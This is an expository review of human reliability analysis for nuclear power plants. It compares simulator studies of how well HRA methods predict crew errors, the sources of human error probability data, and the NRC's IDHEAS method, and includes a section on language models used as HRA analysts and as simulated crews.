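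Many estimates were much too low for the hardest events. One team used ASEP, Swain's simplified version of THERP, and gave an HEP of 0.025 for the relief valve with the misleading indicator, but all seven crews failed. Another team, which combined ASEP with THERP, gave an HEP of 0.02 for isolating the generator without radiation readings, but half of the 14 crews failed. If 0.02 were right, the chance of seven or more failures would be about four in a billion, so even this small sample shows that the estimate was much too low.

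Both teams had assumed that a crew following the emergency procedures no longer has to diagnose anything, so they left diagnosis out of these estimates. But most crews in the complicated tube rupture reached the right procedure by interpreting the readings themselves, not by following an instruction to go there. The NRC concluded that crews keep making judgments throughout a procedure, including when to stop cooling or lowering the pressure, and that analysts should always take this into account.

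The two SPAR-H teams' results show how much depends on the analyst. One team came from the NRC, and the other was Whaley and Blackman of the Idaho laboratory, who had each worked on SPAR-H's official guidance. The NRC team treated most events as pure action, which lowers the nominal HEP tenfold, and cited SPAR-H's documentation as justification. The Idaho team included diagnosis in every feedwater event. The NRC team also counted misleading gauges as complexity, while the Idaho team counted them as poor displays, for which the highest multiplier is ten times larger. The NRC team's estimates were too low for the hardest events, but the Idaho team's were not.

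Many uses of a risk model require only the right order of importance, so the researchers also compared rankings. Taken together, the estimates for the four hardest tube-rupture events fell as the events got easier. But many individual analyses put the events in the wrong order, and some gave nearly the same HEP to events of very different difficulty, even when the team's own written analysis described one as easy and another as full of traps. Several teams acknowledged that they had done little to check whether their final numbers made sense relative to one another.

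The analysts were sometimes too pessimistic. Most teams assumed that a crew that had failed to start feed and bleed in time would probably fail again if given 25 more minutes. One ASEP estimate of the probability of a second failure was 0.31. All seven crews succeeded, although one had only a minute left. By then other readings had changed, and the flat lines on the faulty gauges made the fault easier to see.

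No method consistently overstated or understated the risk. Regulators often use a simple method for a first pass on the assumption that it will overstate the risk, but the results did not support using SPAR-H or ASEP in that way. No method was consistently the most accurate either. ATHEANA and MERMOS, a French method that also builds up stories of how a crew might fail, tended to give fuller accounts of what could go wrong, but their HEPs were not reliably closer to the crews' results.

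### Several teams for each method

In the international study, only SPAR-H had two teams, so the researchers could not usually tell whether a bad estimate came from the method or from the people using it. A second study, at an American plant, addressed this. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes nine teams using four methods. Two teams each used ATHEANA, SPAR-H and ASEP, and three used versions of EPRI's approach, which combines a curve of response times with decision trees about the causes of error. This time the analysts visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the trainers.

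Only four crews took part, and one missed a scenario. All four failed the hardest event, which required them to stop the main coolant pumps and start a smaller pump to protect their seals within about eight minutes of losing cooling water. Three crews took too long to isolate a ruptured steam generator during a loss of feedwater. All four started feed and bleed in time, and all three crews that faced a plain tube rupture handled it without trouble. A fifth event produced no data because it could occur only if a crew waited for the reactor to shut down automatically, and every crew shut it down by hand first.

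For most events, the nine estimates spanned a factor of 10 to 30, less than in the international study. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams using the same method usually produced estimates within about a factor of 10 of one another. This is weak evidence that a shared method brings analysts together, because two teams picked at random from the nine would also usually be closer than the highest and lowest. With only two or three teams per method, the study gives little reason to think that the choice of method mattered much more than the choice of team.

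Some of the variation came from choices the methods leave to analysts. The two ASEP teams agreed about the crew's stress and about how routine the actions were, yet one team's HEPs for carrying out the actions were about ten times the other's. One team used ASEP's own rules, while the other used the THERP tables, which ASEP also allows, and counted more steps. For the plain tube rupture, one team using EPRI's approach counted 14 steps that could go wrong, and another counted two.

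Other differences came from the analysts' judgment. The two ASEP teams got the same information from the trainers about how well one event had been rehearsed. One team gave the crews credit for the training, and the other thought the accident was too difficult for the training to help much. Time estimates also depended on judgment. For the hardest event, EPRI's time curve gives an HEP of 0.01 if the analyst thinks the crew needs 7 minutes to respond, and 1 if the analyst thinks it needs 9. The two teams that reported their estimates chose 6 and 8.5 minutes.

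Differences can also arise from the method and the analyst together. In the plain tube rupture, one SPAR-H team rated the complexity of diagnosis as high, with a multiplier of 5, and the other rated the diagnosis as obvious, with a multiplier of 0.1, a 50-fold difference from one rating. The team that chose 5 had done the more thorough analysis, with a diagram of every decision point in the procedures, but its HEPs hardly distinguished the easiest event from the hardest. Forester and colleagues thought that a simple check of the final numbers would have exposed the problem.

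Extra effort did not reliably improve the estimates. Of the two ATHEANA teams, the one that spent 250 hours on its analysis found more of the ways a crew could go wrong than the one that spent 90. But its estimates for the hardest events were nearly ten times lower than the other team's, and both teams' estimates were too low.

Every team recognized the plain tube rupture as the easiest event, but their HEPs for it differed by a factor of about 1,000, the widest spread of any event. Liao and colleagues took this as a sign that analysts disagree on what the nominal HEP for good conditions should be.

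Teams could also reach similar totals for different reasons. For feed and bleed, one ASEP team attributed almost all of the HEP to slips in carrying out the actions, while the other gave much more weight to diagnosis. A plant relying on the first analysis might improve its switch labels, while one relying on the second might train its crews to recognize the accident sooner.

A method's performance in one study was also a poor predictor of its performance in the next. The ASEP analyses badly underestimated the hardest tube-rupture events in the international study, but ASEP was the only method that did not underestimate the hardest event in the American study.

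Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons why the American predictions were somewhat better overall. Some analysts had taken part in the earlier study, and most knew its results. They may also have understood American crews better than European ones, and the plant visit probably helped. If the analysts improved because they had seen how their predictions failed, the American results may overstate what an ordinary team would achieve.

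### What the tests leave open

Both studies used small samples. When none of 14 crews fails, the result is compatible with any HEP from about 0.0001 to 0.13. The studies could show that estimates for difficult events were far too low, but not whether an HEP of 0.001 for a routine action should have been 0.01. Risk models contain many such small HEPs, and neither study provides much evidence about them.

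Critics can also question how realistic the simulator was. Operators know that no reactor will melt, so they may feel less stress. At Halden, the crews worked from screens instead of the panels they used at their own plant, and each crew had only three people, fewer than the plant would have in an emergency. The NRC acknowledged that the missing operator added to the workload in the complicated feedwater accident, so some of the seven failures there may be due to the experimental setup. The researchers also had to set some time limits stricter than those in a real risk model, because otherwise almost nobody would have failed. The results show how well analysts predicted performance in the simulator, but a plant cannot copy the failure rates into its own risk model.

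Both studies covered only control rooms, and the international one covered only reactors at full power. They did not test predictions about maintenance staff who leave a valve shut or operators working elsewhere in the plant. They also gave the analysts a list of HFEs, so they did not test the search for possible failures, which is the main purpose of ATHEANA and CESA.

The main defense of HRA is that a description of how a crew could fail is useful even if the HEP is inaccurate. For example, if an analyst points out that a procedure depends on gauges that might be wrong, the plant can add a second check without knowing whether crews would fail 20% or 70% of the time. The NRC judged the methods mainly on these descriptions and found that the ones some teams wrote often matched what the crews did.

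But the studies also weaken this defense. Teams using the same method often identified different problems, so a plant might get a useful warning from one team and not from another. A good description did not reliably lead to a good HEP, because most methods give little guidance on how to derive an HEP from a description. The defense is strongest when the goal is to improve a procedure or a control room, and much weaker when a regulator has to decide whether a plant's estimated risk is below a limit, because that decision depends on the number.

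The researchers recommended improving HEP estimates by requiring a closer study of each accident, defining PSFs so that they do not overlap, and checking that harder events get higher HEPs. The NRC also wanted to combine the detailed stories of methods like ATHEANA with the more repeatable calculations of simpler methods. It was already working with EPRI on such a method, which became IDHEAS.

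## Where the error probabilities come from (1960s to 2026)

The simulator tests had too few crews to check the small HEPs that make up most of a risk model. Analysts take those numbers from published tables, panels of experts, plant records and, increasingly, training simulators. How much the numbers can be trusted depends on whether anyone counted both the errors and the opportunities to make them.

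### File cards and expert judgment

Swain's 1963 calculation for the radio operator relied on a data store that the American Institute for Research had compiled in 1962. Sandia wanted its own error rate bank, but its staff described the result in *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)* as "merely a small number of file cards" in a box, which they worked on occasionally. They still considered the 1962 store the most comprehensive list.

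Swain and Guttmann had few error counts to draw on for the THERP handbook. An entry such as 0.003 for misreading an analog meter combines some observation from other settings with their guess about how well it applies to a control room. *Human Error Data Collection and Data Generation* (1990) described THERP as a quasi-database and called valid, usable data "remarkably elusive".

In the early 1980s, the NRC studied whether formal expert judgment could supply the missing HEPs. One method from that period is the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), which Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) presented in *SLIM-MAUD*. Experts choose the PSFs that matter for a group of similar tasks and give them weights that add up to 1. They then rate each task on every PSF, from 0 for the worst conditions to 1 for the best. The weighted sum of the ratings is the task's index, and a formula converts it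 into an HEP:

log₁₀(HEP) = a × index + b

To find a and b, the analyst needs two tasks in the group with known HEPs. If these "anchor" tasks have, for illustration, indexes of 0.2 and 0.8 and HEPs of 0.1 and 0.001, a third task with an index of 0.5 gets an HEP of 0.01. If the safer anchor's HEP were really 0.0001, the third task's HEP would be about 0.003. With SLIM, the experts don't have to name a probability, but the method cannot correct a bad anchor. Agreement among the experts doesn't show that an anchor is right, since they may all have learned from the same tables.

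### Errors without opportunities

Plant records have the advantage over opinion of describing real people in real conditions, but they usually contain only the errors, and an HEP also requires a count of opportunities. Suppose a plant's reports include five valves that technicians left shut after tests. If the technicians did 500 such tests, the HEP is 0.01, and if they did 50,000, it is 0.0001. Nobody files a report when a technician reopens a valve as usual. The count of five may also be too low, because people who notice and correct a slip may not report it.

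The NRC ran into this problem with its Human Event Repository and Analysis system (HERA). According to *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018), researchers reconstructed about one event a month from inspection and incident reports, sometimes guessing at details the reports left out. The repository held about 20 events when the work stopped in 2011. The NRC had selected these events because people had performed badly, so they could help explain how operators fail but not how often.

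### The arithmetic of rare failure

In a simulator, instructors see successes as well as failures, but there are few runs. If the true HEP is p, the probability that n independent crews all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. For 14 crews without a failure, as in some of the Halden events, the bound is 0.19. At that failure rate, one such study in 20 would still record no failures.

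For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3/n. It takes about 300 failure-free runs to show that an HEP is below 0.01, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.001. A single failure raises the second figure to about 4,700. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, counts more than 250 simulator runs at Halden between 2002 and 2018, across more than 30 scenarios. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take about 190 years, even if every run tested the same action.

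Failures are much more informative than successes. When all seven crews missed the leaking valve with the misleading indicator, the same arithmetic put the HEP above 0.65. Bye likewise calls seven failures in seven trials good evidence and 14 successes in 14 trials weak evidence.

### Counting in simulators

Operators train in simulators five or six times a year. To collect the results, the NRC developed SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) with the company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant, as *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* explains. Plants use the software to write training scenarios and review crews' performance afterward, so they have a reason to keep entering data.

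Each data point is one crew's attempt at one training objective, such as noticing that a cooling pump has failed. Before the session, an instructor records the context, including the workload, the time pressure and the kind of thinking required. Afterward, plant staff record whether the crew performed satisfactorily. Chang and Franklin report about 7,000 data points in 2015 and 25,000 in 2018. The 2018 set covered about 2,000 different objectives, with only about 13 crews per objective on average, close to the 14 in the Halden study.

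Analysts therefore pool objectives that have the same recorded context. The NRC has published part of the database, with data up to March 2019. Each row gives a context, the number of trials and the number of unsatisfactory performances. Pooling gives larger samples but assumes that the recorded conditions include everything important. Many combinations of conditions still have few trials or none. An instructor's "unsatisfactory" rating may also differ from the failure in a risk model, so Chang and Franklin include a final step to adjust the result from training to a real accident.

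Korea collects data in finer detail. Researchers there first used 223 simulator records from a database called OPERA to estimate HEPs (Kim, Park and colleagues). In 2017, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute began a larger project, HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction), whose researchers divide a crew's work into 22 types of small task and count both errors and opportunities for each. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) covers 165 training runs in a fully digital control room. It reports 105 errors in about 26,800 opportunities for reading, interpreting and carrying out actions, or roughly 1 in 255.

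The table compares some of these counts with the nominal HEPs in EMBRACE, a method the Korean institute built on the same database. *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

| Task | Opportunities | Errors | Observed rate | EMBRACE nominal HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a reading with a limit | 6,930 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
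| Check the state of an indicator | 9,572 | 19 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Operate a simple control | 2,762 | 37 | 0.013 | 0.0018 |
| Control a changing process by hand | 556 | 29 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Identify the plant's overall state | 197 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0022 |
| Diagnose a fault | 12 | 0 | 0 (upper bound 0.22) | 0.0022 |

The nominal HEPs are mostly lower, at least partly because they describe good conditions, while the observed rates cover all the runs. The database has plenty of evidence about reading displays but very little about diagnosis, which was also the weak point of THERP's tables. EMBRACE gives the same HEP for diagnosing a fault, identifying the plant's state and predicting what will happen next, which suggests that its developers pooled them. The large counts are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the checks are not independent. All 9,572 indicator checks come from the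 same 165 runs, and a confused crew may make several errors in a row.

EMBRACE adds the probability that the crew runs out of time to the probability that it makes an error in following the procedure. It calculates the first probability with the same lognormal formula as EPRI's revised curve, with σ fixed at 0.34 from the Korean data. If a crew typically needs 10 minutes and has 20, the probability of running out of time is 0.021. With EPRI's average σ of 0.57 for actions that follow an alarm, the probability would be 0.11.

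Suppose the procedure requires the crew to compare a tank level with a limit, move to another procedure and operate two controls. The nominal HEPs are 0.00011, 0.00562 and 0.00184 for each control, which add up to 0.0094. High stress multiplies this by 5, giving 0.047. If crews fail to catch half of their errors (an illustrative figure), 0.024 remains. Adding the 0.021 for time gives an HEP of about 0.044. Even with this data, EMBRACE gives any HEP below 0.001 an error factor of 10, so an estimate of 0.0005 has a range of 0.00005 to 0.005.

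### Students and simplified simulators

Licensed operators are scarce, so researchers have also tested students. Park and colleagues compared 36 licensed Korean operators with 36 nuclear engineering students on two simplified simulators, Rancor, which is a very simple model of a plant, and the more detailed Compact Nuclear Simulator. On Rancor, students made errors in 0.9% of opportunities and operators in 0.6%. On the Compact Nuclear Simulator, the rates were 1.0% for students and 0.3% for operators. When participants had to identify the plant's overall state, students were wrong in 9 of 30 attempts and operators in none of 30.

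The choice of simulator could matter more than expertise. Licensed operators failed at controlling a changing process in 15 of 43 attempts on Rancor, the simplified simulator, and in 1 of 128 on the detailed one. The rate in the full-scale Korean control room, 0.052, lies between the two. A study on a simplified simulator can show whether students and operators differ, but its error rates may reflect the simulator more than a plant.

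The NRC's own test facility also uses novices, along with former operators. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, explain that controlled comparisons are difficult because real crews can reach a good outcome by many routes. Their program therefore has a former operator on the research team act as the crew's supervisor to keep the sessions alike. This makes the results easier to compare but removes some of the variation between crews that an HEP ought to include.

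### Updating a prior with simulator counts

When counts are too few to stand alone, analysts can combine them with an existing estimate by Bayesian updating. They express the estimate as a prior distribution, often a beta distribution, with two parameters that act like earlier evidence: a failures and b successes. The prior HEP is a/(a + b). After x failures in n new runs, it becomes

updated HEP = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

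Park and colleagues use a weak prior, with a and b both 0.5. On Rancor, students checked alarms 701 times without an error, so the updated HEP is 0.5/702 = 0.0007. The next table applies the weak prior and two illustrative priors to 14 crews that all succeed and to seven that all fail. Both illustrative priors start from SPAR-H's nominal HEP for diagnosis, 0.01, but with different amounts of confidence.

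| Prior | HEP before | After 0 failures in 14 | After 7 failures in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.94 |
| Worth 50 runs (a = 0.5, b = 49.5) | 0.01 | 0.0078 | 0.13 |
| Worth 1,000 runs (a = 10, b = 990) | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.017 |

An analyst who treats a handbook value as if it rested on 1,000 runs would barely change it even if every crew failed. That much confidence is hard to justify, since many handbook values are based on judgment. Chang and Franklin make a similar point about proposals to use SACADA data in Bayesian networks, where a poorly chosen prior can give the data too much or too little influence.

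Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, builds such networks from SACADA data, expert knowledge and psychological research, and compares their results with operating experience from German nuclear plants and with the American simulator study. Checks against data from elsewhere are valuable because a model's ability to reproduce its own sources is not evidence that it can predict anything.

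### Language models as analysts and crews

Since 2024, researchers have tried using language models to make up for the shortage of data and analysts. *KRAIL* uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a task and its conditions and match them to entries in IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error data. An expert accepts or corrects the match, and the program looks up the error rate, so the model does not generate the HEP itself. An estimate takes under 150 seconds, much less time than a doctoral student needed to classify the same tasks by hand.

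The accuracy test was fairly lenient. It used 96 entries that the researchers had prepared with help from a language model and experts, and it counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five best guesses. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model's guesses included the relevant PSF 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the category. These scores measure agreement with the NRC collection's classification of tasks, not whether the error rate is right for a new situation.

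*From Checklists to Chatbots* gave a language model more of the analyst's job. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios for a ruptured steam generator tube and then analyzed them with IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's method for assessing events. Two experts in the method found the scenarios technically coherent. But the model's analysis mixed up ideas from different HRA methods, skipped the required task analysis and identified the HFEs poorly. Later models may do better, but an error at that early stage would make the result wrong even if the calculation were perfect.

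In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) worries most that fluent text will hide a missing fact. A model may assume that a procedure contains a step the model has never seen, or apply the practice of one type of reactor to another. Hildebrandt proposes dividing the method into small steps, each with required inputs and approved sources, and making the model stop when a source is missing. Some test cases should have "insufficient evidence" as the correct answer. The paper presents a design with an illustrative example, so how much the design improves an analysis is not yet known.

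More ambitiously, *TEAM-SimHRA* uses language models to play the crew. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 take the roles of a supervisor, a coordinator and an operator at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, with instructions describing each person's authority and typical behavior under stress. The program reveals the accident in stages, and another copy of the model scores the conversation. Ten of 23 usable runs for Three Mile Island met all the criteria for resembling the real accident, as did 10 of 19 for Chernobyl. In the Three Mile Island runs that met the criteria, the simulated crew took an average of 135 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 in the real accident.

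That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hidden moderator privately corrected agents that departed from history. At Three Mile Island, it most often stepped in when they began to abandon the mistaken diagnosis too soon. Agents in pilot runs without the moderator had also abandoned it too soon, so the long delay came partly from the moderator's corrections. Scores for procedural errors ranged from 0 to 100% across runs, and every failed run failed on that measure. Both accidents were also chosen because the crews had failed, so even a perfect reenactment would lack the denominator needed for a failure rate, as HERA does.

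The broader objection is that simulating people does not produce data on real people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated survey answers matched human averages but differed in variation and in the patterns within subgroups. This is a serious problem for HRA, where the result often depends on the few crews that respond slowly or misread the situation. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs published experiments with language-model agents as participants and concludes that the agents still fall short of human behavior "in specific, diagnostic ways".

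Researchers could easily run a simulated crew 3,000 times. If it never failed, they could conclude that the model's failure rate was below 0.001, which is useful if the model will be doing the work but is weak evidence about a human crew. A better test would put simulated crews through the Halden accidents without a moderator and compare their failures with those of the 14 real crews. Those results are public and may be in a model's training data, so the test would need accidents with unpublished outcomes.

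## IDHEAS, the US regulator's cognitive method (2013 to 2026)

In November 2006, the NRC's commissioners directed its advisory committee on reactor safety to work with the staff toward a single HRA model for the agency, or toward guidance on which model to use when. The staff reviewed the existing methods and decided to build a new one, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). Estimates were already known to vary with the method and the analyst, and the NRC noted that most methods took their HEPs directly or loosely from THERP. The NRC also had to assess situations outside the older methods' scope, such as earthquakes, reactors already shut down, and emergencies in which workers have to haul portable pumps and generators into place.

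The staff began by reviewing research on human cognition. They planned to derive a general method from it, and then shorter methods for particular jobs, but the parts came out in a different order.

| Part | Published | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| At-power method | 2017 | HEPs for control room crews when something goes wrong inside a running plant |
| General method (IDHEAS-G) | 2021 | The model of cognition, the list of PSFs and the procedure that the specific methods share |
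| IDHEAS-ECA | 2022 (first version 2020) | HEPs for judging plant events and inspection findings, in or outside the control room |
| IDHEAS-DATA | 2025 | The error rates behind IDHEAS-ECA's numbers |

### The at-power method and its test

The NRC built the at-power method with EPRI. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) describe it in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*. The analyst first draws a diagram of the crew's path through its procedures, marking where the crew could fail and where it could recover. The analyst then chooses from a list of crew failure modes, such as ignoring a key alarm, dismissing critical data or skipping a step in a procedure. Each failure mode has a decision tree that branches on the conditions that matter most to it, and each path through the tree ends in an HEP. *Challenges in leveraging existing human performance data*, an exploratory study, had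 looked for measured error rates that could inform these HEPs, but a panel of experts supplied the HEPs in the published method.

The decision trees leave analysts less freedom than SPAR-H's multipliers do, so different teams should agree more. Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, recruited four teams from industry and the NRC, trained them for two days, and compared their results with the project staff's analysis. The teams did not see the probabilities in the trees, so they could not adjust their choices to reach a preferred number.

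For three of the five HFEs, the five estimates spanned about a factor of 10. The spread was about 100 for a plain tube rupture, which every team considered the easiest event, and about 1,000 for lowering the reactor's pressure after a small leak. These spreads are not clearly better than those of the older methods in the American simulator study. For one HFE, two teams got the same HEP because they had picked the same failure modes and branches, so the trees worked as intended once the teams agreed on what could go wrong, but often they didn't agree. One team counted the effect of a missing signal twice, under two failure modes, and another misunderstood some of the PSFs.

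Two of the HFEs came from the American study, so their estimates could be compared with real crews' results. Nine of the ten estimates fell inside the range that those results supported, and the tenth was just below it. This was an easy test to pass because the range was wide. With four crews and no failures, the same statistical calculation gives a range from about 0.0005 to 0.36.

### How an IDHEAS-ECA analysis works

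The general method is a framework for building other methods. In *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, the NRC presents IDHEAS-ECA as an example of a method its staff can develop from this framework. ECA stands for event and condition assessment, which means judging how close a plant event or a piece of broken equipment brought a reactor to an accident.

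The first four of the eight steps in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* involve no calculation. The analyst writes an account of the accident with a timeline, defines the HFE, and looks for critical tasks, which are tasks whose failure alone would make the whole action fail. These tasks are much larger than THERP's steps. An analyst usually needs more than one critical task only when the work moves to other people or another place, as when workers fetch, connect and run a portable pump.

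A critical task can involve up to five "macrocognitive functions", which are broad kinds of mental work:

- detection: noticing signals or gathering information
- understanding: making sense of the situation
- decisionmaking: choosing a strategy or a plan
- action execution: carrying the plan out
- interteam coordination: working with other teams

Each function has one failure mode, the failure of that function. The probabilities are conditional, so a failure of understanding means the crew noticed the right signals and still misread the situation.

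The analyst then considers 20 PSFs, which the NRC calls performance-influencing factors. Three of them determine the base HEP: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17, which include noise, staffing, training and fatigue, have weights. A weight is a ratio of error rates:

w = error rate with the condition ÷ error rate without it

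Each of the three base factors has its own HEP for each failure mode, and the base HEP is the chance that at least one of them causes a failure:

base HEP = 1 − (1 − P_information)(1 − P_familiarity)(1 − P_complexity)

The analyst adds up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1:

P(failure mode) = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

R is a factor for recovery and is normally 1, partly because the underlying data already come from people who check their own or each other's work. The probabilities of the failure modes combine in the same way as the base HEPs do, first within each critical task and then across tasks, to give Pc, the probability of a cognitive failure. The last formula brings in time:

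HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the probability that a crew making no mistakes still takes longer than the time available. The stress of being short of time is instead one of the weighted factors in Pc. HCR and its successors treated time similarly.

Unlike SPAR-H, IDHEAS limits how far good conditions can lower an HEP. Excellent training can cancel a bad condition, such as an unfamiliar scenario, but cannot lower an HEP below the minimum for its failure mode. The NRC intends that minimum to represent the best that a crew with supervision and peer checking can do.

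### Feed and bleed, worked through

The NRC's own risk models of American plants, known as SPAR models, gave the crew's failure to start feed and bleed the same HEP, 0.02, for every pressurized-water reactor and almost every kind of accident. Hunter, Pan and colleagues reanalyzed this failure with IDHEAS-ECA in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*. In their base case, the plant loses outside power, the reactor shuts down, and the backup feedwater also fails. The procedure requires the crew to start feed and bleed as soon as the water in the steam generators gets too low.

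One crew does all the work from the control room, so there is one critical task.

| Function | What the crew has to do | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the loss of feedwater among the alarms from the power failure | 0.003 |
| Understanding | Realize that the steam generators can no longer cool the reactor | 0.001 |
| Decisionmaking | Nothing, because the procedure dictates the response | Left out |
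| Action execution | Start the injection pumps and open the relief valves | 0.0001 |
| Interteam coordination | Nothing, because only one team is involved | Left out |

Hunter and colleagues judged that conditions were good apart from the competing alarms, which raised the probability for detection from its minimum of 0.0001. The three failure modes give

Pc = 1 − (0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9999) = 0.0041

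For Pt, they assumed that the crew has 20 minutes and typically needs 5. They used a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 2, so the slowest 5% of crews need more than 10 minutes. The probability of needing more than 20 minutes is then 0.0005, and the HEP is 1 − (0.9959 × 0.9995) = 0.0046, about a quarter of the old value.

That result depends on several choices that another analyst might make differently. The next table changes one at a time.

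| Change to the base case | Pc | Pt | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0041 | 0.0005 | 0.0046 |
| The analyst counts the alarms as a single signal | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| The crew may hesitate in the hope of restoring feedwater | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| The crew typically needs 8 minutes, as one plant estimated | 0.0041 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| The error factor for time is 3 | 0.0041 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
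| The error factor for time is 6 | 0.0041 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Hunter and colleagues themselves discuss the number of signals, the hesitation and the error factor of 3, and say that the guidance on counting signals needs to be more specific. They considered 2 the best estimate of the error factor. In *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, Chang (2024), one of those colleagues, suggests 2 as a reasonable bound for actions that take a long time, but reports that crews vary more on short ones, with error factors of up to 6 in EPRI's old simulator experiments. Those data include crews that made mistakes and lost time correcting them, which IDHEAS-ECA would count under Pc, so 6 is probably too high for Pt. An error factor of 2 may still be too low for a five-minute action.

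The example also shows why the method is useful. A plant's staff can see that the crowded alarms contribute most of Pc and that Pt depends heavily on how fast the slowest crews are, and they can work on both. The old figure of 0.02 gave them no way to tell what to improve, and it applied equally to accidents as different as the plain and complicated losses of feedwater at Halden.

### Borrowing error rates from other fields

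The numbers in IDHEAS-ECA's tables come from IDHEAS-DATA, which holds error rates from aviation, medicine, rail, the military and psychology laboratories as well as nuclear plants. Xing and Chang (2018) explain in *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* that ideal data would come from the same people repeating the same task thousands of times under identical conditions, and then doing so under every other set of conditions. The existing data instead come from many fields, in different formats and levels of detail.

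The staff classify each result in the method's terms, by the failure mode it measured and the conditions that were present. For example, an air traffic controller overlooking an aircraft would count as a detection failure. The results then go into 27 tables, which the developers combine into the base HEPs and weights.

The justification is that people use the same mental processes in all kinds of work. Noticing a warning light takes attention in a cockpit, an operating theater or a control room, and interruptions disturb attention in all of them. This argument is stronger for weights than for base HEPs. Interruptions might double the rate of missed signals for both laboratory students and licensed operators, even if the students miss far more. A base HEP, however, is an actual rate, so it has to be right for the crew in question. In the feed-and-bleed example, Hunter and colleagues applied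 no weights, so Pc rests entirely on base HEPs.

Even ratios of error rates may not carry over well. In Park and colleagues' experiments, students' error rate was about 1.5 times that of licensed operators on one simulator and more than 3 times on the other, though some of that gap may be chance, since errors were rare.

Ratios from experiments in which people often fail also have a mathematical problem. An error rate of 40% cannot triple, but a rate of 0.1% can, so the same disturbance may have a larger relative effect on people who rarely fail. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratory participants miss 20% of signals in quiet conditions and 40% when interrupted, which gives a weight of 2. If interruptions multiply the odds of an error, as SPAR-H's correction formula assumes, the odds here rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.7. An operator who normally misses 0.1% of signals would then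 miss 0.27% when interrupted, while the weight of 2 would predict 0.2%. The difference is modest for one factor and grows with several.

Chang reports that preliminary comparisons between simulator data and other sources, such as maintenance records, found discrepancies too large to ignore, and the staff do not yet know the causes. One simulator record suggests how the discrepancies might arise. In a training scenario, one of 14 crews failed to notice that a cooling pump had stopped. No alarms were lit beforehand and nothing was distracting the crew, but no procedure told them to look, so detection depended on the operators' own alertness. In the accidents that risk models usually cover, a procedure directs the crew to the signal. An analyst who classifies both cases as "detection, good conditions" would mix two different error rates.

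### Adding or multiplying the weights

Most earlier methods multiply the effects of different conditions, while IDHEAS-ECA adds them. If two conditions with weights of 3 and 5 affect the detection step in the example, which has a base HEP of 0.003, adding gives 0.003 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.021 and multiplying gives 0.003 × 15 = 0.045. With four conditions, each with a weight of 5, adding gives 0.051, while multiplying gives 1.9, which is impossible for a probability. Adding can also give a value above 1, though less often. For example, a base HEP of 0.1 and three weights of 5 would give 1.3.

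The addition rule implies that each condition causes a fixed number of extra errors, whatever else is wrong, while the multiplication rule implies that conditions make each other worse, so that a confusing display does more harm to a tired operator than to a rested one.

The NRC commissioned the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine this rule and the division into base factors and weights. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight developers of earlier methods. None of those methods divided its factors as IDHEAS-ECA does. The developers had no strong views on whether to add or multiply, and generally described their own formulas, many of them multiplicative, as a matter of convention. The few papers that had studied the question directly favored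 addition. However, all but one of the developers believed that the conditions affect one another, which Baweja and colleagues took as a reason multiplication might be right. They concluded that the evidence neither supported nor excluded the division into base factors and weights, and recommended experiments that vary three factors together.

The NRC published the review in April 2024 with a cover memo that describes the findings more favorably than the review does. According to Araguas (2024), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-04*, the laboratory had concluded that the older methods followed "legacy practice" and had no sound technical basis against IDHEAS-ECA's model, which a few meta-studies and data analyses supported. The description of the older methods is a fair account of the interviews. But a weak case for multiplication doesn't support addition, and the review asked for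 more data on both questions.

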